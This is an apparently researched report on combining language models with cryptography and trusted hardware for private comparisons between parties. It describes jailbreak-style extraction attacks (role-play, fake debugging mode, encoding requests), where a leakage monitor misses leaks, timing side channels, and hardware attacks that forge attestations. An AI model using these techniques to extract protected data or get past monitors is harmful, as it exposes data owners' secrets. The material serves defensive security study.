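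The attackers used two kinds of hostile question. The first kind began with a long series of invented examples of a model disclosing secrets. The second used tricks such as role-play, a fake debugging mode or a request to encode the text. These are the results for questions about a document, with the standard deviation over five runs. Accuracy measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

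| | Ministral 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage under attack, original model | 100% | 100% | 59% ± 5 |
| After adversarial training | 20% ± 15 | 12% ± 9 | 21% ± 11 |
| With monitor and paraphraser as well | 3% ± 3 | 1% ± 1 | 2% ± 2 |
| Accuracy, original model | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| Accuracy, full system | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

These leakage figures include paraphrases and hints. Word-for-word leakage alone fell from 57–100% to about 1%. With the full system, leakage under attack was also at most 4% in the other two tasks.

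Average accuracy hardly changed in this task, but the results became much less consistent. Ministral's standard deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so some runs must have been well below average. Gemma's accuracy on shared categories also fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The three models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points on general knowledge and common-sense questions unrelated to the tasks.

The adversarial training sometimes increased leakage. When attackers asked the database version of Gemma to describe or spell out protected items instead of stating them, word-for-word leakage rose from 61% to 89% after the training. The monitor and paraphraser then reduced it to 5%. The system therefore depends heavily on the monitor, which missed between 1 and 13 leaks in tests on 200 samples for each model and task. For OLMo on shared categories, it caught only 75% of the leaks.

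The checks take longer than the answer. Ministral answered a question about a document in 1.9 seconds, the monitor took another 8.6 and the paraphraser, when needed, another 29.4. A clean answer therefore arrived after about 11 seconds and a rewritten one after about 40. Processing several questions together reduced the time per question. A party who waits 40 seconds instead of 11 can infer that the monitor flagged the original answer. The fixed token budget applies only to the first model's answer, so the system would also have to delay clean answers to hide the difference in timing.

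### Why the measured leakage is a lower bound

Duddu and He used Microsoft Presidio, a program that detects personal data, to find the names of people, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that the model should withhold. If Presidio missed an item, the model wasn't trained to withhold it, the monitor didn't check for it and the researchers didn't count it when it leaked. They therefore call the measured leakage a lower bound, and say people would have to label the sensitive items by hand to find the true figure.

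A business plan may contain sensitive facts that include no name, place or date, such as the company's dependence on one supplier. The system could reveal such a fact in every answer and still score zero leakage. The system lets the data's owner decide what is sensitive, so the parties could list these facts themselves, but they would have to think of every fact that could harm them.

The scoring may also have missed leaks of items that were on the list. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the monitor and as the judge of whether an answer hinted at a protected item, so the judge could easily have missed the same hints as the monitor. A judge that only reads the text would also miss leaks through length or style, like those that Fairoze and colleagues found. Duddu and He also left out questions whose correct answer overlapped with a protected item, to keep the measurements clean,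 but in a real comparison the answer often depends on the facts that the parties want to hide.

Duddu and He describe their guarantees as empirical, unlike cryptography's theoretical ones. They considered an attacker who knows about the monitor and writes questions to get past it, and they report that such questions were ineffective after the adversarial training. But the training protects only against changes of limited size that a short search could find, and the tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried. Neither shows that every possible question is safe. Methods exist for proving such limits, but Duddu and He say these methods don't scale to large models.

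The only limit that holds against every attack is the number of possible answers, and this limit is very loose for free text. The model in this system produces 48 tokens for a single question. With a vocabulary of 100,000, those tokens can carry about 800 bits, enough for more than 20 social security numbers.

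## What can the parties verify about the model and its run?

The output limits, the monitor and the fixed token count protect Alice and Bob only if the machine applies them, and the machine may belong to someone neither of them trusts. A dishonest operator could run a different model, copy both inputs and still return a plausible "first" or "second". The main safeguard against this is attestation by a trusted execution environment.

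### How does attestation work?

1. Alice and Bob read the source code of the program that will run the model. Each of them compiles it and computes a hash of the result.
2. The operator starts the program in protected memory. The processor hashes the code as it loads, which gives a value called the measurement.
3. The program hashes the model's weights.
4. The program generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in protected memory.
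5. Alice sends a nonce, a random number that she has never used before.
6. The hardware signs the measurement, the hash of the weights, the public key and the nonce. The secret key for this signature should never leave the hardware.
7. Alice checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. She also checks that both hashes match the ones she expects, that the nonce is hers and that the machine's firmware is up to date.
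8. She encrypts her number with the public key from the statement and sends it.

Bob does the same with his own nonce. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing a statement signed earlier, when the machine was running the right program. Because the signature covers the public key, Alice knows that only the program the processor measured can decrypt her number.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that whoever compiles a program could add something that isn't in the source code, so reading the source isn't enough. The remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. The report also describes the protected program as a generic loader that can run many different models, so the measurement of the code doesn't identify the model, and the weights need their own hash.

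Large models also run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate chips. So in *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, the protected program must obtain a second attestation, from the graphics processor, to confirm that this chip is in the expected configuration.

### What do the signatures cover?

Duddu and He extended attestation from the program to individual runs. Their system produces three main signatures, each of which also covers a nonce.

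| Attestation | What the environment signs | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Model measurement | Hash(weights) | Which model is running |
| Input commitment | Hash(input) | Which data each party supplied |
| Proof of inference | Hash(prompt, input commitments, model measurement, output) | Which output came from that model, prompt and data |

The third signature covers the other two, so swapping the model or an input afterwards would invalidate the third. The monitor and the paraphraser get similar signatures.

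All this takes little time. Hashing the weights took about a minute for each of the three models, which have 7 to 9 billion weights. The system does this only once, at start-up. After that, hashing and signing added less than 0.2% to the time of each run. When the hardware attested a signing key once and the program used that key for everything else, the added time fell to at most 0.014%.

One hardware signature can also cover several parties' answers. The program hashes each party's question and answer, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, which the hardware signs. With four parties, Carol can check her answer using Dave's hash and the combined hash of Alice's and Bob's, without learning anything about the others' questions.

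To commit to a number as her input, Alice should combine it with a long random string before hashing it, as the bank did when it signed her balance. Duddu and He hash the input alone and state that the hash reveals nothing about it. That is roughly true of a long document, but there are only 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers. If Bob saw the hash, he could hash them all in seconds and find the match.

### What a valid signature leaves open

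If the hardware and the program are sound, the proof of inference shows that these weights, with this prompt and these inputs, produced this output. It doesn't show that the output is right, and the signature is valid even if the model names the wrong millionaire. It also doesn't show that the weights are trustworthy, because a model with an undetectable backdoor has a hash like any other.

The hardware also measures only the code loaded at the start. The program itself computes the hashes of the prompt, inputs and output, so Alice has to trust that it does so correctly. Duddu and He's program runs on Python, PyTorch and a full Linux system, which together have millions of lines of code. If Bob found a flaw that he could trigger with a specially made input, he might take over the program after the processor had measured it.

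A signature on one run also doesn't rule out other runs. Duddu and He's models choose their words partly at random, so an operator who favours Bob could repeat a close comparison until Bob wins, then deliver only that answer with a genuine signature. If the program accepted Alice's encrypted number more than once, the operator could also let Bob test a series of numbers against it and find hers by halving the remaining range each time. A stateless environment keeps no record that would reveal either abuse.

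Alice and Bob can prevent both if the program creates new keys for every comparison, accepts one input from each party and erases the keys after giving one answer. If the operator restarts the program, the new copy has different keys and can't read Alice's old message.

### Why are closed models harder to attest?

With an openly available model, Alice can download and hash the weights, test them for as long as she likes, and then insist that the run use weights with that hash. The owner of a closed model won't let her do this.

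Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a closed model can still run in a trusted execution environment. The owner encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a program with the right attestation, so the machine's operator never sees the weights. The program could also give Alice a hash of the decrypted weights, but she could compare it only with a value from the owner. A matching hash would show her that the model was the same as last week's, which is useful if she tested it last week through the owner's service. The hash wouldn't let her examine the weights for hidden components, and she would have to test again after every update.

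The program that loads the weights can't be secret in the same way. The owner wants to know that it doesn't leak the weights, and Alice wants to know that it doesn't leak her data, so both have to be able to read it.

In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid placing the weights and the private data on the same protected machine. They consider it too expensive to run a complete model in a separate protected environment for each customer. In their system, Talaria, the customer's environment handles the text, while the provider's ordinary graphics processors multiply disguised data by the weights. But they assume that the provider follows the protocol, and Talaria gives customers no evidence of which weights the provider used.

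### Can anyone show that the data are gone?

Alice can't confirm by inspection that no copy of her number exists anywhere, so she has to rely on an argument about the program. If the code she has read sends out only the answer, and the hardware hides the program's memory from the operator, nobody else should have had a chance to copy her number. When the program ends and its keys disappear, any encrypted data left behind should be unreadable.

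This argument fails if the code is carelessly written, and software for running language models often is. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, studied programs that run models on users' own computers. They put a random marker in each prompt and searched for it later.

- They recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered, because the software had made several copies while processing the request and hadn't erased them. Overwriting memory removed many of the copies but not all.
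- Some applications also stored prompts on disk in readable form.
- In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, one logged-in user could load another user's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 trials.
- Over an ordinary internet connection, they could tell from the response time whether the software had already processed the beginning of a prompt. The two cases were perfectly distinguishable for all four models they tested.

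A trusted execution environment running the same version of llama.cpp would produce a valid attestation and could still leak Alice's conversation to the next user. The attestation would help her only if somebody had found the flaw and she knew to reject that version.

These programs were made for convenience. A system for private comparisons can leave out saved conversations, logs and caches shared between users, the features that caused most of the problems. Restarting the program after every comparison also helps with the copies left in memory, because each new run starts with clean memory and new keys. Alice can check that the code does all this, but not that the hardware works as the code requires.

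### How have researchers broken the hardware?

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its socket.

The first was Battering RAM, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, the board costs less than 50 euros and let them extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. It makes two memory addresses refer to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. The board can start doing this after the server has booted, so checks made at start-up don't catch it.

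The WireTap attack recovers the attestation key from Intel's SGX using second-hand equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack took 45 minutes.

Both attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, again for less than $1,000. The attack exploits these servers' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always look the same when encrypted.

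To sign an attestation, an Intel processor needs a secret number that it uses only once. The signing software fills a small table with precomputed values, then looks up entries according to successive pieces of the secret number. Chuang and colleagues recorded each entry's encrypted form, then recovered the number piece by piece by watching which entries the processor read back. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature, so they needed only one signature to get the key.

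The researchers attacked an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning fully trusted. With the machine's key, they could sign false attestations for programs that ran with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer's graphics processor as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

An operator with such a key could send Alice a valid attestation for the agreed program and then read her number on an ordinary computer. A key extracted from any trusted machine would work, so the operator wouldn't have to attack the one Alice thinks she is using.

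### How did the makers reply?

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against people with physical access to a server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that the new attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a response to the Battering RAM researchers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both rule out any fix. Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software or firmware updates couldn't stop it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't change the memory encryption on existing processors.

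The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It is less helpful to Alice and Bob, who chose this hardware so that they wouldn't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only machines they know are in secure data centres. That makes the attacks much harder, but Alice and Bob must then trust whoever runs the data centre and whoever keeps the list of accepted machines.

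Guards can't stop attacks that need only software. Four teams have described such attacks, which an operator could carry out without opening the server.

| Attack | Hardware | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Prompts to a language model |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, and false attestations |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP | The root secret for attestation |
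| PowerHooK | AMD SEV-ES and SEV-SNP | Parts of encryption keys, from power readings |

TDXRay is the attack most directly relevant to private comparisons. Before a language model can read a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) observed which parts of the table the tokenizer read and reconstructed the prompt. The lookups happen on the main processor before the text reaches the graphics processor, so protection on the graphics processor doesn't help. All three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable, and Intel's security guarantee excludes leaks of this kind. They also built a tokenizer that reads the table in the same pattern whatever the text is, and it slowed the model only modestly.

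BadFuse defeats a safeguard against outdated firmware. AMD's processors hash a root secret repeatedly to get the key for each firmware version, with more hashing for older versions. Somebody who breaks old firmware gets an old key and can't reverse the hashing to find a newer one. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used a flaw in the start-up code built permanently into the chip to load their own firmware at an outdated version level and extract the root secret. They could then sign as any version, including the latest. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. Alice can protect herself by refusing attestations from Milan processors, since AMD's certificates identify the processor generation.

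Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, achieved the same result in a different way, by misdirecting traffic inside the processor as it started up. This gave them access to protected memory and let them forge attestations. AMD considers PowerHooK another way to exploit weaknesses that were already known.

Attestation depends on cryptography too. Intel's attestation signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Valsorda suspects that the discoveries of December 2026 have weakened curves of that size. If he is right, a wealthy attacker could forge the signatures without access to a server. So if Alice and Bob use trusted hardware, they still rely on the protocol's mathematical assumptions, as well as on assumptions about the hardware.

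### Can an AI agent tell whether its environment is secure?

In the comparisons so far, ordinary software checks the attestation before Alice sends anything. But she may have an AI agent that holds her secrets and decides how much to reveal, like the agents in Stephenson and colleagues' scheme for selling inventions. The agent's calculations are the same on a protected machine as on any other, so its only evidence about where it is running is what it reads in its context window.

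Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to such evidence. Ten models each acted as a seller's agent and answered a buyer's question about an invention. The researchers tested each model on ten inventions in four situations and ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything).

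| What the agent read | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a trusted execution environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

Compared with the claim alone, a failed attestation reduced average disclosure for all ten models, by between 40% and 99%. With a passing attestation, seven models revealed more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The other three revealed less, including GPT-4o, which fell by 0.53. The overall average changed little because these large increases and decreases mostly offset each other.

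The models also revealed more when the prompt included an unsupported statement that they were in a secure environment, which anyone who controls the prompt can add.

The agents did not run in a trusted execution environment, and the attestation was a simulated tool result of "true" or "false". Bottazzi and Park point out that in a real deployment, outsiders couldn't see the replies to score them. They also assume that an agent reveals more because it believes its environment is secure, but a model might reveal less for other reasons. For example, the mention of security may have made GPT-4o more cautious.

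Even a perfectly rational agent could learn little from the word "true", because a dishonest operator could supply it. Ordinary software on Alice's own computer should verify the signature and give the agent her secrets only if the check succeeds.

### Can the parties check the answer by running the model again?

The parties can also check a computation by repeating it, but with a language model, even an honest repetition can give a different result. Computers round numbers when they add, so the total depends slightly on the order. For example, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 in ordinary computer arithmetic, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes out as 1. Graphics processors often change the order of additions depending on how many requests they are handling at once, and the tiny difference that results can change which word the model chooses.

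In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different replies. He then fixed the order of additions in the model's arithmetic, which made all 1,000 replies identical but slowed the model down.

A checker can also allow for small differences. In a method proposed by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in November 2025, the checker repeats the run with the same random seed and measures how far the words differ from the expected ones. Within 300 tokens, this method could almost always detect that a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model.

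A private comparison gives the checker only one word to check. If the repeated run clearly favours "second" but the operator reported "first", something went wrong. When the model is almost evenly split, a correct run could have produced either word, so a dishonest operator is least likely to be caught cheating.

The greater difficulty is that repeating the run requires both inputs, and neither Alice nor Bob has both. They could send their data to two trusted environments from different manufacturers and accept an answer only if both outputs match. An attacker would then have to break both environments to forge an answer, but could still read the data by breaking either one.

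### Could a zero-knowledge proof replace the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights or the inputs. The verifier needs only the output, the proof and commitments to the hidden values. These commitments work like the hashes above.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much quicker than doing it. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two large matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv. This takes far fewer operations than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proofs of inference apply related checks to every layer of the model and hide the matrices from the verifier.

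Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, the same run takes a graphics processor roughly a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues proved a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model about a hundred times smaller, in under 25 seconds. Two companies that want to compare business plans could wait 15 minutes, but the strongest models are far larger, so their proofs would probably take longer.

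These systems work with whole numbers instead of a model's usual fractions, so the model in the proof is a rounded version of the original. Alice and Bob should run their tests on the rounded version.

A proof of this kind would be especially useful for a closed model, because the owner could commit to the weights once and keep them secret. It also wouldn't depend on Intel's attestation keys staying secret. But like a proof of inference from trusted hardware, it shows only that these weights produced this output, not that the answer is right.

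The proof also can't hide Alice's number from the machine that produces it, because that machine needs both inputs in readable form. The parties could run the prover inside a trusted execution environment. If an attacker then broke the hardware, Alice and Bob would lose their privacy, but the attacker still couldn't give them an answer that the model hadn't produced.

### Which guarantees are lost?

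A protocol offers two guarantees that none of these checks closely matches. The first is an adjustable security parameter. Each bit that Alice adds to the labels in a garbled circuit doubles the work of searching for a label and adds very little to her own work. With a model, she has to double the number of error-free tests to halve the upper bound on its error rate.

The other is safe composition. Suppose Alice and Bob want to compare their bids and then use the result to calculate a price. If the comparison has a simulation proof, they can analyse the whole procedure as though a trusted third party had made the comparison. Ran Canetti proved general theorems of this kind around 2000. An ordinary simulation proof is enough when the steps run one after another, but steps that run at the same time need a stronger proof. Nobody has a similar theorem for a model's behaviour. Only the output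 limit composes, because the bits it allows in each run add up.

| Guarantee | Evidence for a protocol | Evidence for a model | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A proof that the messages reveal nothing beyond the answer | Attestation, an output limit and tests for leaks | Protection if the hardware fails, and any assurance that the released bit answers only the agreed question |
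| Correctness on all inputs | A proof that covers every pair of numbers | Tests on a sample of inputs | Assurance about untested inputs, including those a dishonest party chooses |
| Fixed function | A circuit that both parties can read, with checks against substitution | Hashes of the weights and the prompt | A readable definition of the function, and protection against input text that changes the question |
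| Stated assumption | Named mathematical problems that anyone can try to solve | Trust in the hardware, the software and the model's behaviour | A precise assumption from which privacy follows by proof |
| Adjustable security parameter | Longer labels, with each extra bit doubling an attacker's work | More tests, with twice as many needed to halve the error bound | A cheap way to make failure negligible |
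| Safe composition | Theorems that let a larger system treat the protocol as a trusted third party | A limit on the total number of bits released | Assurance that the model behaves the same way as part of a larger system |

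## Can a model and cryptography be combined?

Alice and Bob can use both a protocol with a proof and a model that can read a business plan. They can run the model under the protocol, have a model write the program that the protocol runs, or use a model to prepare the inputs and decide when to run the protocol.

### Running the model under a protocol

Private inference runs a model under cryptography so that whoever does the computing does not see the input. In a private comparison, Alice and Bob would do the computing together. They could in principle turn the whole model into one garbled circuit, but most systems use more efficient techniques, such as secret sharing. Alice splits each number x that represents her text into a random number s, which she keeps, and x − s, which she sends to Bob. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed power of two, so each share alone looks random. Bob splits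 his numbers the same way.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying such numbers by matrices of weights. If the weights W are public,

W·x = W·s + W·(x − s),

so Alice multiplies her share, Bob multiplies his, and they needn't exchange any messages. Some steps multiply two secret numbers, which takes one exchange of messages and some random numbers prepared beforehand.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores z into positive fractions that add up to 1, is much more expensive:

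softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Alice and Bob can't apply the exponential in softmax to their shares separately, because eˢ + e^(x − s) doesn't equal eˣ. They have to find the largest score, subtract it from every score to keep the numbers manageable, approximate the exponential with simple formulas for different ranges, and divide, all without seeing any of the values. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out that functions like softmax take most of the time under cryptography, whereas matrix products take most of the time in an unprotected model.

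Finding the largest of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons, each a small millionaires' problem. BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million weights, does this for every token in each of its 144 attention units. For a text of 128 tokens, that makes 2.3 million comparisons. At 8.7 kilobytes each, the garbled circuits described earlier would require about 20 gigabytes for this step alone.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) requires only 0.9 gigabytes of messages per party for the entire run. It uses function secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a function into two keys, one for each party. Each party applies its key to the same public number and gets a result that looks random. Combining the two results gives the function's value at that number.

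The public number must not reveal x, so the dealer also picks a random mask r, and the parties reveal only x + r. They can still find out whether x is below a threshold β, because

[x < β] = [x + r < r + β] ⊕ [x + r < r] ⊕ w.

Here a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, sums wrap around, and w is 1 if r + β wraps. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 15, with x = 7, r = 10 and β = 5. The parties see 7 + 10 = 17, which wraps to 1. Since 1 is less than both r + β = 15 and r = 10, and w is 0, the result is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0, which is correct because 7 isn't less than 5. The keys hide r and both thresholds, and each party holds only a share of w and of the result.

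FuseFSS handles exponentials and similar functions in the same way. One pair of keys returns all the comparison bits, and another returns the coefficients of the formula for the range that contains x. These functions still take 42% of the running time on BERT-base, down from 56% in SIGMA, the 2024 system that FuseFSS builds on.

### What does private inference cost?

*Puma* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) took just under five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It needs three computing parties, so Alice and Bob would have to recruit a third. BumbleBee needs only two, but Das and colleagues list its time as 832 seconds, about 14 minutes.

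Later systems are much faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, so one party can run the model on text that another has encrypted.

| System | Who computes | Model and length of text | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three parties | LLaMA-7B | Under 5 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | LLaMA-7B | About 14 minutes |
| SIGMA, as timed by Ma and colleagues | Two parties, with keys from a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 10.9 seconds |
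| FuseFSS | Two parties, with keys from a dealer | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds |
| TurboFHE | One party with eight graphics processors | Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | 21.6 seconds |

The table doesn't show how much the cryptography alone has improved. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, while SIGMA and FuseFSS ran on graphics processors. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. In every paper, the main speed-up also involved something besides a better protocol, such as different hardware or a simpler model.

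The FuseFSS time also leaves out the preparation. For 64 tokens, the dealer must supply 134 gigabytes of keys, which the parties can use only once. Sending them at one gigabit per second would take about 18 minutes. The dealer never sees the texts, but if it told Bob the masks, Bob could subtract them from the public numbers and work out Alice's text. Alice and Bob would therefore need a third party again, although it could learn nothing without help from one of them.

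One pass is enough if the model immediately answers "first" or "second". But 64 tokens is only about 50 words, far shorter than two business plans, and a model that reasons before answering needs another pass for every token it writes. GPT-5 used 585 tokens on average to find the largest or smallest of a few numbers. If each pass took as much time and key data as FuseFSS's pass over 16 tokens, writing that many tokens would take nearly an hour and require 40 terabytes of keys.

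The models are also small. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would take from about two minutes to several hours per token. A larger model is likely to judge business plans better, so for now Alice and Bob would have to accept somewhat worse judgement to get the proof.

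Other methods are faster but guarantee less. In *STIP*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues disguise the data by shuffling matrix rows and columns, and report a delay of 31.7 milliseconds for LLaMA2-7B. Their bound on leakage is weaker than a simulation proof, and Das and colleagues report severe attacks on other shuffling schemes. *Maverick* (2026) lets a laptop check the work of an untrusted server running a model with 400 billion weights, at 7 to 15 tokens per second. At that speed, it verifies the computation but does not hide the input.

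### What does private inference leave unprotected?

Private inference restores the protocol's protection of inputs. Under FuseFSS, a semi-honest party could simulate everything it sees from its own shares and some public sizes. Alice and Bob no longer have to trust Intel's attestation keys or a server's owner. But most systems don't restore protection against malicious parties. Of the 62 that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 allow for malicious ones.

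Encryption doesn't improve the model's answers. If the model favours the second business plan without encryption, it will also favour it with encryption. The encrypted model may behave slightly differently from the original, since 40 of the 62 systems approximate some of the model's functions and another 14 alter the model. Ma and colleagues found differences of at most 0.6 percentage points across 13 tests on small models.

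Prompt injection also works as before, because the protocol would run the model on Bob's hidden question about Alice's suppliers as it would on any other input. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make it harder to monitor for abuse. The parties could also run a monitor model under the protocol, but its forward passes would add to the computation.

Finally, the parties must limit the output inside the protocol. A model scores every token in its vocabulary, and LLaMA-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If Alice and Bob revealed all the scores, each could learn far more than one bit. They should instead treat the scores for "first" and "second" as another millionaires' problem, comparing them under the protocol and revealing only which is higher.

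The owner of a closed model would have to take part to supply the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, notes that every cryptographic method it covers needs the provider to run the protocol.

### Letting a model write the program

A model can be useful without reading any private data. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a firm and want to know whether they target any of the same customers. They describe the question to a model, which writes a program. Both read the program and test it on invented data. They enter their real data only after they agree on a final version, using either a protocol that runs the program as a circuit or trusted hardware.

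The model needs to see only the question, because the program it writes must work for any customer lists. It never sees either party's data, so it can't leak the data or follow instructions hidden in it. Alice and Bob can therefore use the strongest closed model on anybody's server, without attestation. They should still word the question carefully, since asking for a program to compare two takeover bids would reveal to the provider that somebody is planning a takeover.

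In the simplest case, the firms divide customers into five age ranges. Let aᵢ be 1 if Alice's firm targets range i, and let bᵢ be 1 if Bob's does. The program is

overlap = (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ (a₃ ∧ b₃) ∨ (a₄ ∧ b₄) ∨ (a₅ ∧ b₅),

where ∨ means "or". Each ∨ costs one AND gate, so the circuit has nine, and its garbled tables take 288 bytes. There are only 1,024 possible pairs of inputs, so Alice and Bob can test all of them.

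They still need to look for flaws that such tests miss. For example, a programmer would naturally write a loop that stops at the first shared range. It always gives the right answer, but in trusted hardware its running time could reveal which range matched. A garbled circuit avoids this leak because Bob evaluates every gate whatever the inputs are.

### How reliably do models write such programs?

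A program for secure computation can't choose its next step based on a secret value, so it has to calculate both branches of an "if" and then select one under encryption. It also mustn't accidentally reveal an intermediate result. *SPDZCoder* (2025) reports that models struggled to translate ordinary Python into MP-SPDZ, a widely used system for secure computation, and gives them translation rules written by experts.

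*MPC-Patch-Bench* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) tested eight models on repairing 205 faults in five software libraries for secure computation. It checked the repairs by running ordinary tests, comparing the secure results with unencrypted ones and searching the code for unsafe patterns, such as revealing a secret value inside a loop.

| Model | Repairs that passed ordinary tests | Repairs that also passed the other checks |
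|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 (22.9%) | 33 (16.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 (21.0%) | 35 (17.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 (19.5%) | 24 (11.7%) |

The leading models repaired at most 2 of the 41 faults in MP-SPDZ. This probably understates what a model could do for Alice and Bob, because the tests date from March and April 2026, each model had one attempt with no chance to run its code and correct it, and repairing a large library is much harder than writing nine gates. But of the repairs that passed the ordinary tests, between 11% and 40% failed the other checks, depending on the model, so a program for secure computation can give correct answers and still be unsafe.

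Alice and Bob can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model write an ordinary function and using an established compiler to turn it into a circuit. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at a task somewhat like this than at checking graph colourings itself. But Alice and Bob must then trust the compiler, and Yichen Li and colleagues found logic errors in several such compilers in 2024.

A machine-checked proof can reduce the amount of code the parties have to inspect. They write a short specification, such as "the output is 1 exactly when some range appears in both lists", and the model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The parties don't need to trust the model, because a small proof checker rejects faulty proofs. This matters most when the program has too many possible inputs to test them all. With 1,000 age ranges instead of five, there would be 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible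 pairs of inputs.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested how often models could write a program and prove that it met a given specification. The models succeeded in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are now more than a year old, so the rates should be higher today. Proofs can also cover the rest of the system. In 2017, José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues built software for Yao's protocol with machine-checked proofs for both the protocol and the compiler that produces the circuit.

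If both parties have checked the program, all the protocol's guarantees hold again, including correctness on every input and a function that neither party can change. But somebody must still be able to write the specification. "Some range appears in both lists" is easy to specify, but "riskier business plan" isn't. The firms have the same problem if Alice writes "young professionals" in her marketing plan and Bob writes "graduates in their first job" in his.

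### Letting a model decide when to use cryptography

An employee of Alice's firm might ask an AI assistant, "Are we after the same customers as Bob's firm?" The assistant has to recognise that the question calls for the overlap program and run it. If it makes a mistake, something other than the model must protect the data.

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from J.P. Morgan, puts a fixed program called a wrapper around the model. Before the system runs, somebody tags each piece of data with a rule about who may read it. The wrapper encrypts whatever the model sends, so only people with the right key can read it. In one example, a model confuses two employees, Aron and Aaron, and sends Aaron's salary to Aron's manager. Aron's manager can't read the message because the wrapper has encrypted it for Aaron's manager.

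When the model calculates a result from several pieces of data, only someone entitled to read all of them can decrypt it. This stops a user from finding out whether a colleague earns more than $100,000 by asking for one salary if so and another if not. But the rule is too strict for the two firms. The overlap depends on both customer lists, and nobody may read both, so nobody could read the answer. AgentCrypt allows exceptions for approved tools with their own rules about who may see the output. The firms could approve the overlap program as such a tool, with a rule that lets both firms read its one-bit answer.

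In tests on 914 scenarios, the wrapper protected the data every time, while the model completed the task correctly in 84%. When two people or records had similar names, the model was right only 51% of the time. Perfect privacy is expected here because the wrapper doesn't depend on the model's decisions. However, it does need correct tags. The system stops if a tag is missing, but if somebody has tagged a confidential list as public, the wrapper will release it.

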